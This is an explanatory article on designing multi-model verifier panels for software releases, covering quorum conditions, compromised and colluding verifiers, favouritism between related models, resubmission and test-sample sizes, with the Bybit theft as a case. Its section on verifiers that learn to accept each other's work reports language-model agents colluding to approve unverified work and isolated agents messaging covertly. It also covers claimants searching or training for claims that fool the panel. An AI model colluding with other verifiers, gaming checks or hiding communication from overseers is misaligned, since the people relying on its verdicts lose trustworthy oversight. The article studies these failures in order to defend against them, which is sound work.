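| Two | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 |

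Two colluding verifiers decide every claim in a two-of-three panel. If the panel needs all three votes, one compromised verifier can't force an acceptance but can block everything. Blocking may be the better failure, because a company notices within a day that no releases are being approved, while it may learn of a false acceptance only when customer data appears online. But a careful adversary could vote honestly for months and misvote only on the claim it cares about, so its record would look as good as any other verifier's.

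Shared errors between the two honest members lower one of these figures and raise the other. In the earlier example of the outdated access list, both honest members accept 2.09% of false claims. The probability that at least one errs is then 5% + 5% − 2.09% = 7.91%, slightly lower than 9.75%, because overlapping mistakes cover fewer claims. If all three members must accept, the adversary needs both honest members to err, and the probability of that rises from 0.25% to 2.09%.

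More verifiers also give an attacker more targets. If each has an independent 1% chance of being compromised, about 3% of three-member panels contain at least one compromised member. Suppose a compromised verifier accepts every false claim and an uncompromised one accepts 5% of them. Each verifier's overall false acceptance rate is then 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.0595, but a two-of-three panel's is only 0.0102. If all three models run through one account, however, anyone who steals it controls all three votes. A 1% chance of that theft raises the panel's false acceptance rate to 0.0172.

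A veto limits the damage from a compromised model. In the company's panel, the scan can block a release by itself. If the scan misses 5% of leaks and the model is compromised, the panel accepts 5% of false claims, because the model supplies the second vote whenever the scan misses a leak. That is ten times the rate with an honest model, but about half the 9.75% under a plain two-of-three vote.

### How large a panel has to be

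He and Yu combine compromised members and honest mistakes in one set of conditions. Take a panel of *N* verifiers with a quorum of *q*. At most *f* members are compromised. At most *e* honest members accept the same false claim. On a true claim, at most *u* honest members fail to supply a usable acceptance, because they reject, abstain or time out. The quorum then has to satisfy three conditions:

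- *q* > *f* + *e*. A false claim can collect *f* acceptances from compromised members and *e* from honest ones who are mistaken, so the quorum must be larger than their sum.
- *q* > (*N* + *f*)/2. This prevents two conflicting results from both reaching a quorum.
- *q* ≤ *N* − *f* − *u*. Compromised members may withhold their votes on a true claim, so the remaining usable votes must be enough.

The condition on conflicting results matters when more than one computer collects votes. Suppose the company has two release servers, and only one build may go live. One honest verifier approves build A, another approves build B, and a compromised verifier sends one server an approval of A and the other an approval of B. Both builds then have two votes out of three. Any two groups of *q* verifiers share at least 2*q* − *N* members. If that number exceeds *f*, at least one honest verifier would have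 to approve both builds, which honest verifiers don't do.

With three verifiers and none compromised, a quorum of two satisfies all the conditions as long as *e* and *u* are at most 1. With one compromised, no quorum works even if the honest members never err, because the second condition requires more than two votes and the third allows at most two. If a trusted counter makes conflicting results impossible, the second condition no longer applies and a quorum of two works, but only if *e* and *u* are both zero. A two-of-three panel can therefore withstand one compromised member only on claims that both honest members get right.

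To tolerate one compromised member, one honest false acceptance and one unusable honest vote, a panel needs a four-of-six threshold, or three-of-five with a trusted counter. The table gives the error rates when one member is compromised and the others err independently at the usual rates.

| Panel | Needs a trusted counter | False acceptance | False rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two of three | Yes | 0.0975 | 0.19 |
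| Three of five | Yes | 0.0140 | 0.052 |
| Four of six | No | 0.0012 | 0.081 |

Going from three verifiers to five cuts the adversary's chance of success to about a seventh. Requiring four of six approvals stops even more false claims, because a false claim still fails if two honest verifiers wrongly accept it along with the compromised one.

He and Yu define *e* and *u* each as a limit that the panel exceeds only with some small stated probability, and a designer has to estimate both from tests. If verifiers share a misconception, *e* can be so large that no quorum works. He and Yu illustrate this with invented figures for seven verifiers, one of them compromised. If five honest members might accept the same false claim and two might be unusable on a true one, safety requires all seven votes, but at most four are sure to arrive. If a more varied panel lowers *e* to two and *u* to one, only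 a quorum of five works.

### Why a vote count cannot guarantee the truth

He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes can guarantee that accepted claims are true. Any set of votes that the rule accepts, such as two acceptances and one rejection, could have been cast on a true claim, or on a false claim if the verifiers who accepted it were mistaken. The rule receives the same votes in both cases, so it accepts both claims. Signatures and larger quorums don't help, since honest verifiers can sign a mistaken vote and any number of them can be mistaken together.

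To get a guarantee, the designer needs something besides the count. He and Yu list four possibilities: a mechanical test that always settles whether the claim is true, a trusted verifier, independent evidence for the claim, or a justified limit on how many honest verifiers will accept a false claim. The two-of-three calculation relies on the last, with a limit based on the 5% error rate and the assumption that verifiers err independently.

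The proof allows errors of any kind, including a panel that is wrong every time, so it is not evidence that real panels are unreliable. Its practical use is for judging other people's assurances. If a supplier says "three models approved it", the buyer still needs to know how often those models approve false claims together.

### Verifiers that learn to accept each other's work

In recent experiments, language models that repeatedly checked one another gradually began to collude. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3.6-27B work together for ten rounds. In each round, both agents did a task and then judged each other's work. They had to reject the work unless they had received its complete log. But the logs ran to thousands of characters and each agent could send only about a thousand, so the rule always required rejection.

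In the first round, the agents followed the rule. After each verdict, they learned whether the other's work had been right, and it was right 87% of the time. A verdict that matched the truth earned 10 points, so accepting without evidence earned 8.7 points on average and following the rule earned 1.3. The agents kept private notes from round to round, where they began to reason that the rule couldn't mean what it said. Both agents accepted without the required log 65.0% of the time over all ten rounds, and 97.5% of the time in the last four.

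A moderate penalty wouldn't have removed the incentive to accept blindly. By the paper's formula, if a right verdict earns one point and a wrong rejection loses one, a wrong acceptance would have to lose more than 12 points for following the rule to score higher than blind acceptance. The required penalty grows as the agents become more competent, because blind acceptance is then right more often.

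A company that rewards verifiers for matching the outcome has the same problem. If 90% of claims are true, a verifier that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, while an honest verifier with the usual error rates is right 90.5% of the time. The first verifier scores almost as well as the second, even though it is useless because it never rejects a false claim.

Luo and colleagues then trained the model with a different reward. It lost a point whenever it accepted work without the log, even if the work was right, and gained a point for a correct verdict based on the log. Joint acceptance without the log fell from 65.0% to 1.0%, and the agents did their own tasks about as well as before. The trained model still accepted 92.3% of the time when it received the full log, so it hadn't simply learned to reject. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in only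 8.5% of its verdicts. These results are strong, but they come from one model in one game, tested on ten sequences of tasks.

Cahyono (2026), in *Sticky Collusion*, studied what happens once such a habit has formed. He ran a shorter version of the game with three models and saved 15 pairs of agents for each model at the point where both agents had twice accepted without the log. He then resumed each pair with one thing changed. The table shows how often both agents accepted afterwards.

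| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and the agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Ten-point penalty, with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

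Pairs that never received a reward never colluded, so the reward started the collusion, but memory kept it going. Replacing one agent after the reward stopped ended joint acceptance only because the replacement followed the rule. The remaining agent still accepted unverified work in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. When the reward continued, collusion formed again within five rounds in 69 of 90 runs, even though the replacement used a different developer's model. Cahyono chose only pairs that had already colluded, so these rates probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general.

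Only five of the 15 Gemini pairs and four of the 15 DeepSeek pairs had made an explicit agreement before they first accepted together. One Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other pairs, including all 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs, at least one agent had relaxed the rule without any stated agreement.

Agents with a history of collusion still checked the work when they could. When Cahyono lifted the message limit and planted faulty work, these agents read the full log, and they accepted the faulty work in only two of 135 cases. The rule they had stopped following was one that nobody could satisfy, so a designer should make sure that verifiers can obtain whatever evidence the rules demand.

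The company's panel differs from both games because its three models judge someone else's claim. The company can avoid the conditions that led to collusion by starting each verifier with an empty memory and giving it no score for earlier votes. A private channel may change agents' behaviour even without a reward. *Colosseum* (2026) gave two agents a secret channel without telling them to collude, and their scores on measures of collusion differed from those of agents without one. Keeping agents apart can also fail in practice. METR, a group that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages on a shared board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

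### Coordination without messages

Even with sealed votes, verifiers might also coordinate without communicating if each expects the other to vote in a certain way. Two copies of a model could each reason that the other, being a copy, would accept the claim, and accept it for that reason.

The evidence for collusion between agents that can't communicate is much weaker than for agents that can. Cahyono cites work by Aharon and colleagues which found that, without communication, models from the same family more often converge on the same choice. But the models in that kind of test are trying to match, so it doesn't show whether they would try to match on a false claim when instructed to judge it honestly. Cahyono's own experiment doesn't show this either, because even the pairs that made no explicit agreement could read each other's messages.

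Feedback could also lead verifiers to vote as if they had colluded, without any coordination. In the game that Luo and colleagues used, an agent earned points when its verdict matched the truth, whatever the other agent did. Two verifiers that never communicated could each learn from such a reward to accept everything.

Two wrong acceptances let a false claim through whether the verifiers colluded or shared a misconception, but the cause matters when a designer predicts future errors. A test with known false claims should reveal a shared misconception, though it might miss collusion if the verifiers coordinate only when they recognise a real decision. Using separate model families prevents the simplest form of collusion, in which two copies of a model predict each other's answers, but models from different developers may still reason alike.

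### Favouritism towards related models

A verifier can favour a claim because of who wrote it, even if no one has agreed to collude. Researchers have measured this mostly by asking models to choose the better of two answers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested judges from four families of open-weight models. For each of 194 prompts, each judge compared every pair of answers from the four families in both orders, giving 9,312 judgements in total. No judge rated its own answers, because a different model from its family wrote them.

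Awuni and colleagues measured favouritism by keeping the answers fixed and changing the judge. They checked, for example, whether Qwen's answers got more support from the Qwen judge than from the other three. By this measure, all four judges favoured their own family, by 6.7 percentage points on average. The effect was almost unchanged when they accounted for human readers' preferences on items where two readers agreed. Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others would confuse favouritism with quality. On that measure, the Qwen judge seemed to favour its family by 16 points and the Yi judge not at all, mainly because Qwen's answers were better and Yi's were worse.

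*Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) made the same kind of comparison with larger models judging smaller models from the same family, and found weaker effects.

| Family | Extra support from its own judge, *Who Judges Matters* | Extra support from its own judge, *Generating Constructive Feedback* |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma | +8.4 points | +3.8 points |
| Qwen | +7.6 points | −2.8 points |
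| Yi | +7.6 points | not tested |
| Llama | +3.4 points | +2.6 points |

Qwen's change of sign suggests that favouritism depends on the task and the model version as well as the family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges gave higher scores to other models in their families, after accounting for quality, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which tested models that read images as well as text, every judge favoured its own outputs to some degree. On one set of questions in *UDA* (2025), judges ranged from underrating their own answers by 38% to overrating them by 90%. A designer therefore can't assume a standard correction and has to measure each verifier's bias towards each claimant.

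Familiarity may be part of the cause. Awuni and colleagues measured how predictable each judge found each answer, and text from a model in the judge's own family was about twice as predictable per word fragment as other text. Including predictability in their statistical model shrank the family effect by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the rest of the preference, but if it does, removing the author's name from a claim would not be enough, because the judge would still find the text's style familiar.

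None of these five experiments measured accept-or-reject votes on false claims, so they don't give a value for *a*. The closest evidence is the finding in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that verifiers accept more wrong solutions from models that resemble them. Suppose that a 6.7-point preference raised a related verifier's false acceptance rate from 5% to 11.7%. The two-of-three panel's rate would rise from 0.73% to 1.36% with one such verifier, and to 3.8% with three. Favouritism of this size is much less harmful than a compromised verifier, but it would remove most of the benefit of voting if all three verifiers were related to the claimant.

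### Claimants who try again

A panel's false acceptance rate applies to one vote on one claim. If the claimant can resubmit a rejected claim and get fresh, independent votes, the chance that it passes at least once in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − FA)ⁿ

where FA is the false acceptance rate for one attempt.

| Panel | One attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verifier | 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% |
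| Two of three | 0.73% | 7.0% | 51.7% |
| Three of five | 0.12% | 1.2% | 10.9% |
| Three of three | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| Two of three, one always accepts | 9.75% | 64.2% | over 99.9% |

A person would probably give up long before the hundredth attempt, but an AI agent instructed to get its change released might keep editing and resubmitting until something passed, even if it didn't intend to deceive anyone.

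In practice, votes on repeated submissions are rarely independent, because a model that reads the same claim twice usually gives the same answer. Resubmitting an identical text therefore helps the claimant less than the table suggests. Rewording the claim, reordering the evidence or waiting for a model update makes the new votes less dependent on the earlier ones.

Resubmitted claims are also much more likely to be false than first submissions. If 10% of first submissions are false, about 80% of the claims that a two-of-three panel rejects are false. If all the rejected claims are resubmitted unchanged and get fresh votes, 2.9% of those that pass are false, compared with 0.08% of those that passed the first time. The rate rises because the panel has already passed most of the true claims and removed them from the queue, even though the verifiers are no worse than before.

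The company can't ban resubmission, because fixing a fault and trying again is what it wants its engineers to do. It can set rules that separate a repair from another roll of the dice:

- An unchanged claim with an unchanged evidence package gets its recorded result instead of a new vote.
- A claimant who resubmits has to state what has changed and answer each reason for the earlier rejection.
- Attempts count against the release, not the account that submitted it. Otherwise ten agents could make ten attempts each.
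- A withdrawn claim counts as an attempt once any vote has arrived, so that a claimant can't cancel after seeing a rejection.

The quorum can also rise after a rejection. Suppose a first submission needs two of three acceptances and every later one needs all three. Over ten attempts, a false claim passes with probability at most 0.00725 + 9 × 0.000125 = 0.0084, compared with 0.070 if the quorum stays at two. Fewer than 1% of true claims fail twice, since they fail the first vote with probability 0.028 and the second with probability 0.271. These figures assume independent errors, and a compromised verifier could still block every resubmission, so a person should review any claim that fails twice.

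### Claims selected or trained to pass

Limits on resubmission don't help if the claimant can test claims in private. The company's three models are commercial products that anyone can use. A claimant who knows which models are on the panel can write many versions of a false claim, try each on those models privately, and submit only one that passes, so the company sees a single attempt.

If the models' errors are independent, finding a version that fools at least two of the three takes 1 ÷ 0.00725, or about 138 tries on average. Fooling all three takes an average of 8,000. Both numbers are small for a program that can generate text for hours. If the models usually repeat their votes, the version found this way will probably also pass the real panel.

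Knowing even one member of the panel helps a claimant. If the claimant can reliably fool that verifier, the false acceptance rate rises to 9.75%, the same as if an adversary controlled it. A claimant that can reliably fool two verifiers can get a false claim accepted, since two approvals are enough.

He and Yu address this problem when they define *e*. A limit estimated on ordinary claims holds on average over those claims, but an adversary who has studied the verifiers can look for the rare ones on which they fail together. To protect against such an adversary, the limit would have to hold for every claim that anyone could submit, and a low error rate on a random test set is very weak evidence that it does.

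Training can do the same search automatically. If the company trains its code-writing model using the panel's acceptance as the reward, the model gets the same reward for a false claim that passes as for a true one. Over thousands of examples, training would favour whatever passes, including any phrasing or omission that happens to get past these three verifiers. The panel's acceptance rate would rise, and the company could easily mistake this for better code.

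A sensible precaution is to keep the release panel out of training altogether and use different verifiers for the reward. The company could also keep its choice of models secret, or draw three at random from a larger pool for each claim. Suppose a claimant's text fools three models in a pool of nine, and the other six always reject it. A fixed panel of the three fooled models would always accept the text, while a random panel of three would include at least two of them in 19 of the 84 possible draws, or 23% of the time. But over ten fresh draws, the chance of at least one acceptance rises to 92%, so random selection works only with a limit on attempts.

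Verifiers that don't read the claimant's words are harder to game this way. The scan tests whether a customer record comes back, and the claimant's wording can't change that result. A claimant could still adapt the code to hide leaks from the scan, for instance by making it recognise the scanner's requests, so the company should vary when and from where it scans.

### The vote counter and the approval screen

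An attacker who can change the result after the vote doesn't need to fool any verifier. If a bug or an intruder makes the vote counter report an acceptance for 1% of false claims, the company's false acceptance rate is at least 1%, however good the verifiers are. If two-of-three voting would itself accept 0.725% of false claims, the combined rate is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.00725 ≈ 0.0172, or 1.72%.

Signed votes reduce this risk. Each verifier signs its vote and the digest of the change it examined, and nobody can produce that signature without the verifier's secret key. The release system then checks the signatures and counts the votes itself, so a corrupted counter can withhold a result but can't invent one. However, the program that calls a language model holds the key and signs for the model, so whoever controls that program controls the vote. If one program calls all three models, compromising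 it is enough to control all three votes.

The system that shows verifiers what they are approving can fail in the same way, and the largest known cryptocurrency theft happened like this. On 21 February 2025, thieves took more than $1.4 billion from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. (Communications of the ACM's *Behind the Bybit Crypto Theft* puts the loss at $1.46 billion.) The money was in a wallet that released funds only after at least three authorised people had signed. Rivas, Santos and Sanz (2025), in *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack*, reconstruct the attack for the security company NCC Group:

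1. The attackers compromised the computer of a developer at Safe{Wallet}, which made the web page that Bybit's signers used, and added malicious code to that page.
2. The code did nothing unless a Bybit signer was about to approve a transaction from this wallet.
3. It then saved a copy of the intended transfer and sent the signer's device a different transaction, which handed control of the wallet to the attackers.
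4. After the signer approved, the code put the original details back, so that the next signer would see a routine transfer.

The wallet's program correctly counted enough valid signatures, but they were for an altered transaction that the signers had never meant to approve. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) notes that all the signers used the same compromised page. Requiring more signatures would have added more people looking at the same false screen.

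What the signers saw on their signing devices is less certain. Rivas and colleagues infer that the web page showed the intended transfer, while the devices probably showed the altered one in long strings of characters that few people could read. The operation type was visible and would have differed from that of an ordinary transfer, but Bybit had approved a legitimate transaction of the same type a month earlier. The devices may therefore have shown the signers evidence of the change in a form they couldn't use.

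The program that sends the claim and evidence package to an AI panel is a similar weak point. If an intruder changes that program, three honest verifiers could examine a harmless build while the release system prepares to ship a different one. The digest in each signed vote protects against this only if the release system calculates a new digest from the files it is about to ship and stops unless it matches the digest in the vote. Safe{Wallet} added a comparable check after the theft, and its servers reject a signature that doesn't match the proposed transaction.

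Rivas and colleagues also suggest a separate service that tests each transaction against fixed rules before it goes through. It could have refused any transaction that changed who controlled the wallet, whatever the signers' screens showed. The company could similarly have its release system block any build that adds a page without a login check, even if all three verifiers accept it. When a person makes the final decision, that person should open the build and the verifiers' reasons in a different program from the one that collected the votes.

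## Testing the panel and monitoring it in use

So far the software company has only assumed its error rates. To rely on the panel, it has to measure them by testing the three verifiers together, because separate scores don't show whether their errors fall on the same claims.

### Testing the three verifiers together

A joint test has four steps:

1. Collect true and false claims whose answers someone has established without using the verifiers.
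2. Fix the instructions, model versions, evidence packages and quorum that the panel will have in use.
3. Have all three verifiers vote blind on every claim.
4. Count how often each of the eight possible vote patterns occurs, separately for true and false claims.

The table shows invented results for two panels on 1,000 false claims. In both panels, each verifier wrongly accepts exactly 50 claims.

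| Votes of A, B and C | First panel | Second panel |
|---|---|---|
| Accept, accept, accept | 0 | 18 |
| Accept, accept, reject | 3 | 3 |
| Accept, reject, accept | 2 | 2 |
| Reject, accept, accept | 2 | 4 |
| Accept, reject, reject | 45 | 27 |
| Reject, accept, reject | 45 | 25 |
| Reject, reject, accept | 46 | 26 |
| Reject, reject, reject | 857 | 895 |
| Accepted under two of three | 7 | 27 |

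The second panel accepts nearly four times as many false claims, although all six verifiers would score the same if tested individually. The second panel's verifiers also agree more often, which a careless buyer might take as a sign of quality.

The same counts give the error rate of any other rule without new votes. In the second panel, requiring all three to accept would let through 18 false claims, and requiring A and at least one other would let through 23. If the company uses these counts to choose a rule, it should measure that rule again on new claims, since the rule may have done best on the first set by chance. He and Yu propose the same precaution. If verifiers can abstain, there are 27 patterns to record instead of eight.

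Finding claims with known answers takes the most work. According to He and Yu, the answers can come from executable tests, formal model checking, fixed policy programs, trusted outside verifiers or documented expert rulings. For false claims, the company could use past releases that leaked data and copies of sound builds in which an engineer has planted a leak. True claims are harder to find because nobody can easily prove that a build has no leak. A build that outside testers have attacked for months without success is a reasonable substitute.

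Even a few wrong labels can distort the result. Suppose 1% of the claims labelled false are really true. The panel rightly accepts about 97% of those, so a panel with a true false acceptance rate of 0.725% would appear to have a rate of 1.7%. Labels from a model that resembles the verifiers make the panel look better than it is, because mistakes the verifiers share with that model count as successes. Whoever checks the labels shouldn't see the panel's votes, because if they recheck only the claims it seemed to get wrong, corrections can only improve its score.

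### How many false claims a test needs

Suppose the panel accepts none of *n* false test claims. If its real false acceptance rate were *r*, the chance of that result would be (1 − *r*)ⁿ. To support a rate below *r* at 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 5%, so

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − *r*), rounded up

To support a rate of 0.725%, the independence formula's figure, the company needs to test the panel on 412 false claims and have it accept none. For a rate of 0.1%, it needs 2,995. The number needed is about three divided by the target rate. If the panel accepts one or two of the claims, the company needs more of them to support the same rate.

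| Rate to support at 95% confidence | No false acceptances | One | Two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | 628 |
| 0.725% | 412 | 653 | 867 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 |

All of these are false claims. If only 10% of ordinary submissions are false, the company would have to establish the answers to about 4,120 of them to obtain 412 false ones. It can add false claims to the test without biasing either error rate, because it calculates the two rates separately. But the share of accepted claims that are false will then be higher in the test than in use.

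A good panel can easily fail the smallest test, which allows no errors on 412 false claims. A panel with a real error rate of exactly 0.725% would pass only 5% of the time. To pass 90% of the time, it would need a real error rate of about 0.026%. A company that expects its panel to be only slightly better than the target should therefore plan a larger test that allows a few errors.

The tester has to fix the number of claims and the number of permitted errors before the test starts. The 95% confidence level no longer holds if the tester stops as soon as the results look good, or tests many panels and reports only the best. For example, if ten panels each have a true rate of accepting false claims of 0.725%, and each is tested on a separate set of 412 false claims, there is a 40% chance that at least one panel will accept none of them.

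These numbers also limit what anyone can claim about unanimous votes. If the verifiers err independently, all three accept a false claim 0.0125% of the time, and confirming that rate would take a test with 23,965 false claims. He and Yu warn that a few hundred examples can't support a claim of one error in a million, which would take about three million examples. If the test is too small to support the target rate, they advise reporting the weaker rate that it does support.

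### Claims the test leaves out

The calculation assumes that the test claims are a random sample of the false claims the panel will check in use. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, likewise require software test inputs to be statistically representative of those in operation. They add that the reliability of one program can vary considerably from one user to another.

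The outdated access list misleads all three models on 2% of false claims, which raises the panel's false acceptance rate to 2.27%. If the engineers who build the test always attach a current list, they will measure a rate of about 0.28%, roughly one eighth of the real one. Adding more test claims with current lists would only make the company more confident in the wrong figure.

Random sampling from real submissions avoids this bias but can still miss rare causes. If a fault affects one false claim in 1,000, a random sample of 412 false claims has a 66% chance of missing it. Deliberate attacks make this problem worse, because an attacker can choose the rare case every time. The company should build a separate set of hostile claims. He and Yu suggest poisoned evidence that all verifiers share, ambiguous policies, hidden instructions, corrupted search results and traps designed for one model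 family. The company should report those results separately, because averaging them with results from ordinary claims would require knowing how often attacks will happen.

### The limits of testing very reliable systems

Aviation engineers reached the limits of this kind of testing decades ago. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a system that is allowed to fail on at most one in a billion ten-hour flights. To see one failure, testers would wait on average over a million years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

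Voting doesn't remove the problem. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails about once in 100,000 hours. If the versions were independent, two of three would fail together about three times in ten billion hours. If the real rate were one in ten million hours, more than 300 times higher, a test lasting 100 years would still have about a 92% chance of showing no joint failure, and the testers might conclude that the versions were independent. Testing can therefore reveal dependence only when joint failures are common enough to observe.

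A release panel is easier to test than a flight computer. Butler and Finelli calculate that a system receiving ten inputs a second would need about 1.1 million years of testing to meet their target, while a system receiving one input a day would need only 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. The company's panel may vote only a few times a day, and its models could work through 2,995 test claims in days, but false claims with known answers are scarce. Butler and Finelli similarly note that tests often run much slower than normal operation because each output has to be checked for correctness.

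Fixing each error as it appears helps less and less. Littlewood and Strigini report test data from a command and control system whose programmers removed faults as they found them. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Testing tends to find the frequent faults first, so the remaining ones take longer to find. A repair can also introduce a new fault. If the company rewrites its prompts after a false acceptance, it should test the new prompts on claims it didn't use during the rewrite.

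According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 still recommends statistical testing, while recognising that it can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. For a panel, it makes sense to claim a rate of 1% or 0.1% if the test supports it, and to rely on something other than votes where the harm requires a much lower rate.

### Estimating error rates without known answers

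Since known answers are scarce, a designer may want to estimate error rates from the votes alone. This is possible if the verifiers err independently. In the simplest case, two verifiers err with the same probability *p* on true and false claims. They disagree when exactly one of them errs, so their disagreement rate *d* is 2*p*(1 − *p*). Solving for *p* gives

*p* = [1 − √(1 − 2*d*)] ÷ 2

If they disagree on 9.5% of claims, each must err on 5%. With three verifiers of unequal skill, the three pairwise disagreement rates are enough to find all three error rates:

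(1 − 2*p*₁)² = (1 − 2*d*₁₂)(1 − 2*d*₁₃) ÷ (1 − 2*d*₂₃)

and likewise for the other two.

Most verifiers have different error rates on true and false claims. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, shows that pairwise agreement is then not enough to estimate these rates, and uses the frequencies of all eight vote patterns instead. The frequencies add up to 1, so seven of them are free to vary, which matches the number of unknowns: the share of claims that are true and two error rates for each verifier. The equations always have a second solution with true and false swapped, so the designer also has to assume that the verifiers are usually right.

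This method, like Dawid-Skene, infers accuracy from agreement, so shared errors make verifiers look more accurate than they are. Suppose half of all claims are false, and a common cause makes all three verifiers err on 2% of claims, true and false alike. Their other errors are independent, and each verifier errs on 5% of claims in total. Any two then disagree on only 5.8% of claims, and the formula gives an error rate of 3% for each verifier. Using all eight patterns gives the same estimate. The company would then calculate a two-of-three error rate of 0.26%, although the real rate is 2.27%. If the verifiers were three copies of one model that never disagreed, the method would estimate an error rate of zero, however often they were wrong.

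If only two of the verifiers share the cause, the method also makes the independent verifier look the least accurate. Each verifier still errs on 5% of claims, but the formula gives 3% for each of the related pair and 6.9% for the independent one. A company that replaced its "worst" verifier on this evidence would remove the one that protects it most, much as the Airbus computers rejected the only working sensor.

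Only some of the method's failures can be detected from its results. Corrada-Emmanuel tested it on trios of classifiers that each sorted 1,000 items into two classes. In one trial, correlated errors led to the square root of a negative number, which proved that the independence assumption was false. Another trial with the same dataset gave a plausible but badly wrong answer. It estimated that a class of 400 items had 211, and that one classifier was about 80% accurate on that class when the true figure was 55.5%. A plausible result therefore doesn't prove that the classifiers' errors are independent. The company can use such estimates to notice that something has changed, but shouldn't present them as the panel's error rates.

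### Watching the panel in use

The company can mix *hidden test claims*, whose answers it already knows, into the ordinary queue. They must look like real submissions, and the release system must keep a planted build from going live if the panel accepts it. At 20 false test claims a week, the company would collect 412 results in about 21 weeks.

Hidden claims reveal a large deterioration much sooner. If the panel's false acceptance rate jumps to 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance within 59 claims, or about three weeks, is 95%. One false acceptance doesn't prove that the panel has got worse, because a panel with a steady rate of 0.725% would make at least one in 59 claims 35% of the time. Individual votes are more informative because they show a model's errors even when the other two outvote it. If one model's false acceptance rate rises from 5% to 20%, its expected number of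 wrong votes in 60 claims rises from three to twelve.

The company can count split votes on every claim because it doesn't need to know the correct answers. It should count them separately for each claim type, since the overall rate can stay level while splits become rarer on login checks and more common on data deletion. If 14% of the votes on login claims normally split, 200 such claims should produce about 28 splits, and usually between 19 and 38. A fall to ten could mean that the claims have become easier, or that a new tool has started giving all three verifiers the same faulty summary. Hidden login claims would help the company distinguish between these explanations.

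Later audits can find errors that every verifier missed. The company should give a random sample of accepted claims, including unanimous ones, to an auditor who uses a different method and doesn't know how the verifiers voted. To support the statement that fewer than 1% of accepted claims are false, the auditor has to examine 299 and find none false. If 10% of submissions are false and the outdated list is in circulation, only about 0.26% of accepted claims are false, so 299 audits would find fewer than one on average. Audits are therefore better for discovering unknown causes of error than for estimating rates. Some should wait a few months, because incident reports and customer complaints may provide evidence that wasn't available at release. The company should also audit some rejected claims to learn how many sound releases the panel blocks.

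### Retesting and expiry

A test result applies to the configuration that produced it. A new model version can change a verifier's errors, and a new prompt or shared source can change all three verifiers at once. He and Yu turn this into a procedure:

1. Define the kinds of claims, evidence and tools that the test will cover.
2. Test candidate panels on claims with established answers to estimate *e* and *u*, the limits on honest false acceptances and unusable honest votes.
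3. Allow for sampling error by taking the upper confidence limit of both estimates, and choose a panel and quorum that still meet the safety conditions.
4. Sign a record of the panel, the quorum, the estimates, the versions and sources used, and an expiry date.
5. Before each vote, check that the claim falls within the tested kinds and that nothing in the record has changed.

They propose that the record expire after a limit "typically set to 30 days" and be renewed only after a test on fresh claims. It would lapse at once if a model, tool or document collection changed, if response times or capability left the agreed range, or if an audit found a safety violation. The system would then switch to a stricter quorum or send claims to people until someone had repeated the test. With three verifiers and none assumed compromised, the stricter quorum is all three. Sending claims to people is safer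 if the concern is a shared error, because requiring unanimity does little to catch one.

He and Yu report no experiment to support this proposal and give no evidence that 30 days is better than ten or 90. Following it could also be expensive. To support a rate below 0.725% every month, a company would need at least 412 fresh false claims each time, or about 14 a day. For 0.1%, it would need about 100 a day. Many companies would probably do better with a large test after every known change and a steady flow of hidden claims between changes.

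Developers can also change a commercial model without telling its users. He and Yu recommend treating such a model as a changed verifier unless a contract fixes its version or the user detects any change and retests. They suggest continuously running a standing set of test claims to catch these changes. The hidden claims can also be used for this.

### When unanimity should lower confidence

A long run of unanimous votes can be a sign that the verifiers have stopped checking. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect using police line-ups. In its example, a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But 1% of line-ups are biased, and in those 90% of witnesses pick the suspect whether or not the suspect is guilty. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three unanimous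 identifications raise the probability of guilt to about 94%, and no number of them raises it to 95%. With ten, the probability falls to about 59%, because a biased line-up is then the more likely explanation.

With only three votes on each claim, a panel is more likely to meet the problem across a series of claims. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the program calling the company's models has a fault and sends all three the same old, harmless build every time. The models then accept everything. In normal operation, with 10% of submissions false and the usual independent error rates, all three accept a claim with probability

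0.9 × 0.9³ + 0.1 × 0.05³ = 0.656

The probability of unanimous acceptance is 1 with the fault and 0.656 without it, so each consecutive unanimous acceptance multiplies the odds that the fault is present by 1 ÷ 0.656, or 1.52. If the fault is present, an accepted claim has a 10% chance of being false, the same as any other submission.

| Unanimous acceptances in a row | Probability of the fault | Probability that the latest claim is false |
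|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15% | 0.02% |
| 10 | 6.3% | 0.64% |
| 20 | 82% | 8.2% |
| 30 | 99.7% | 10% |

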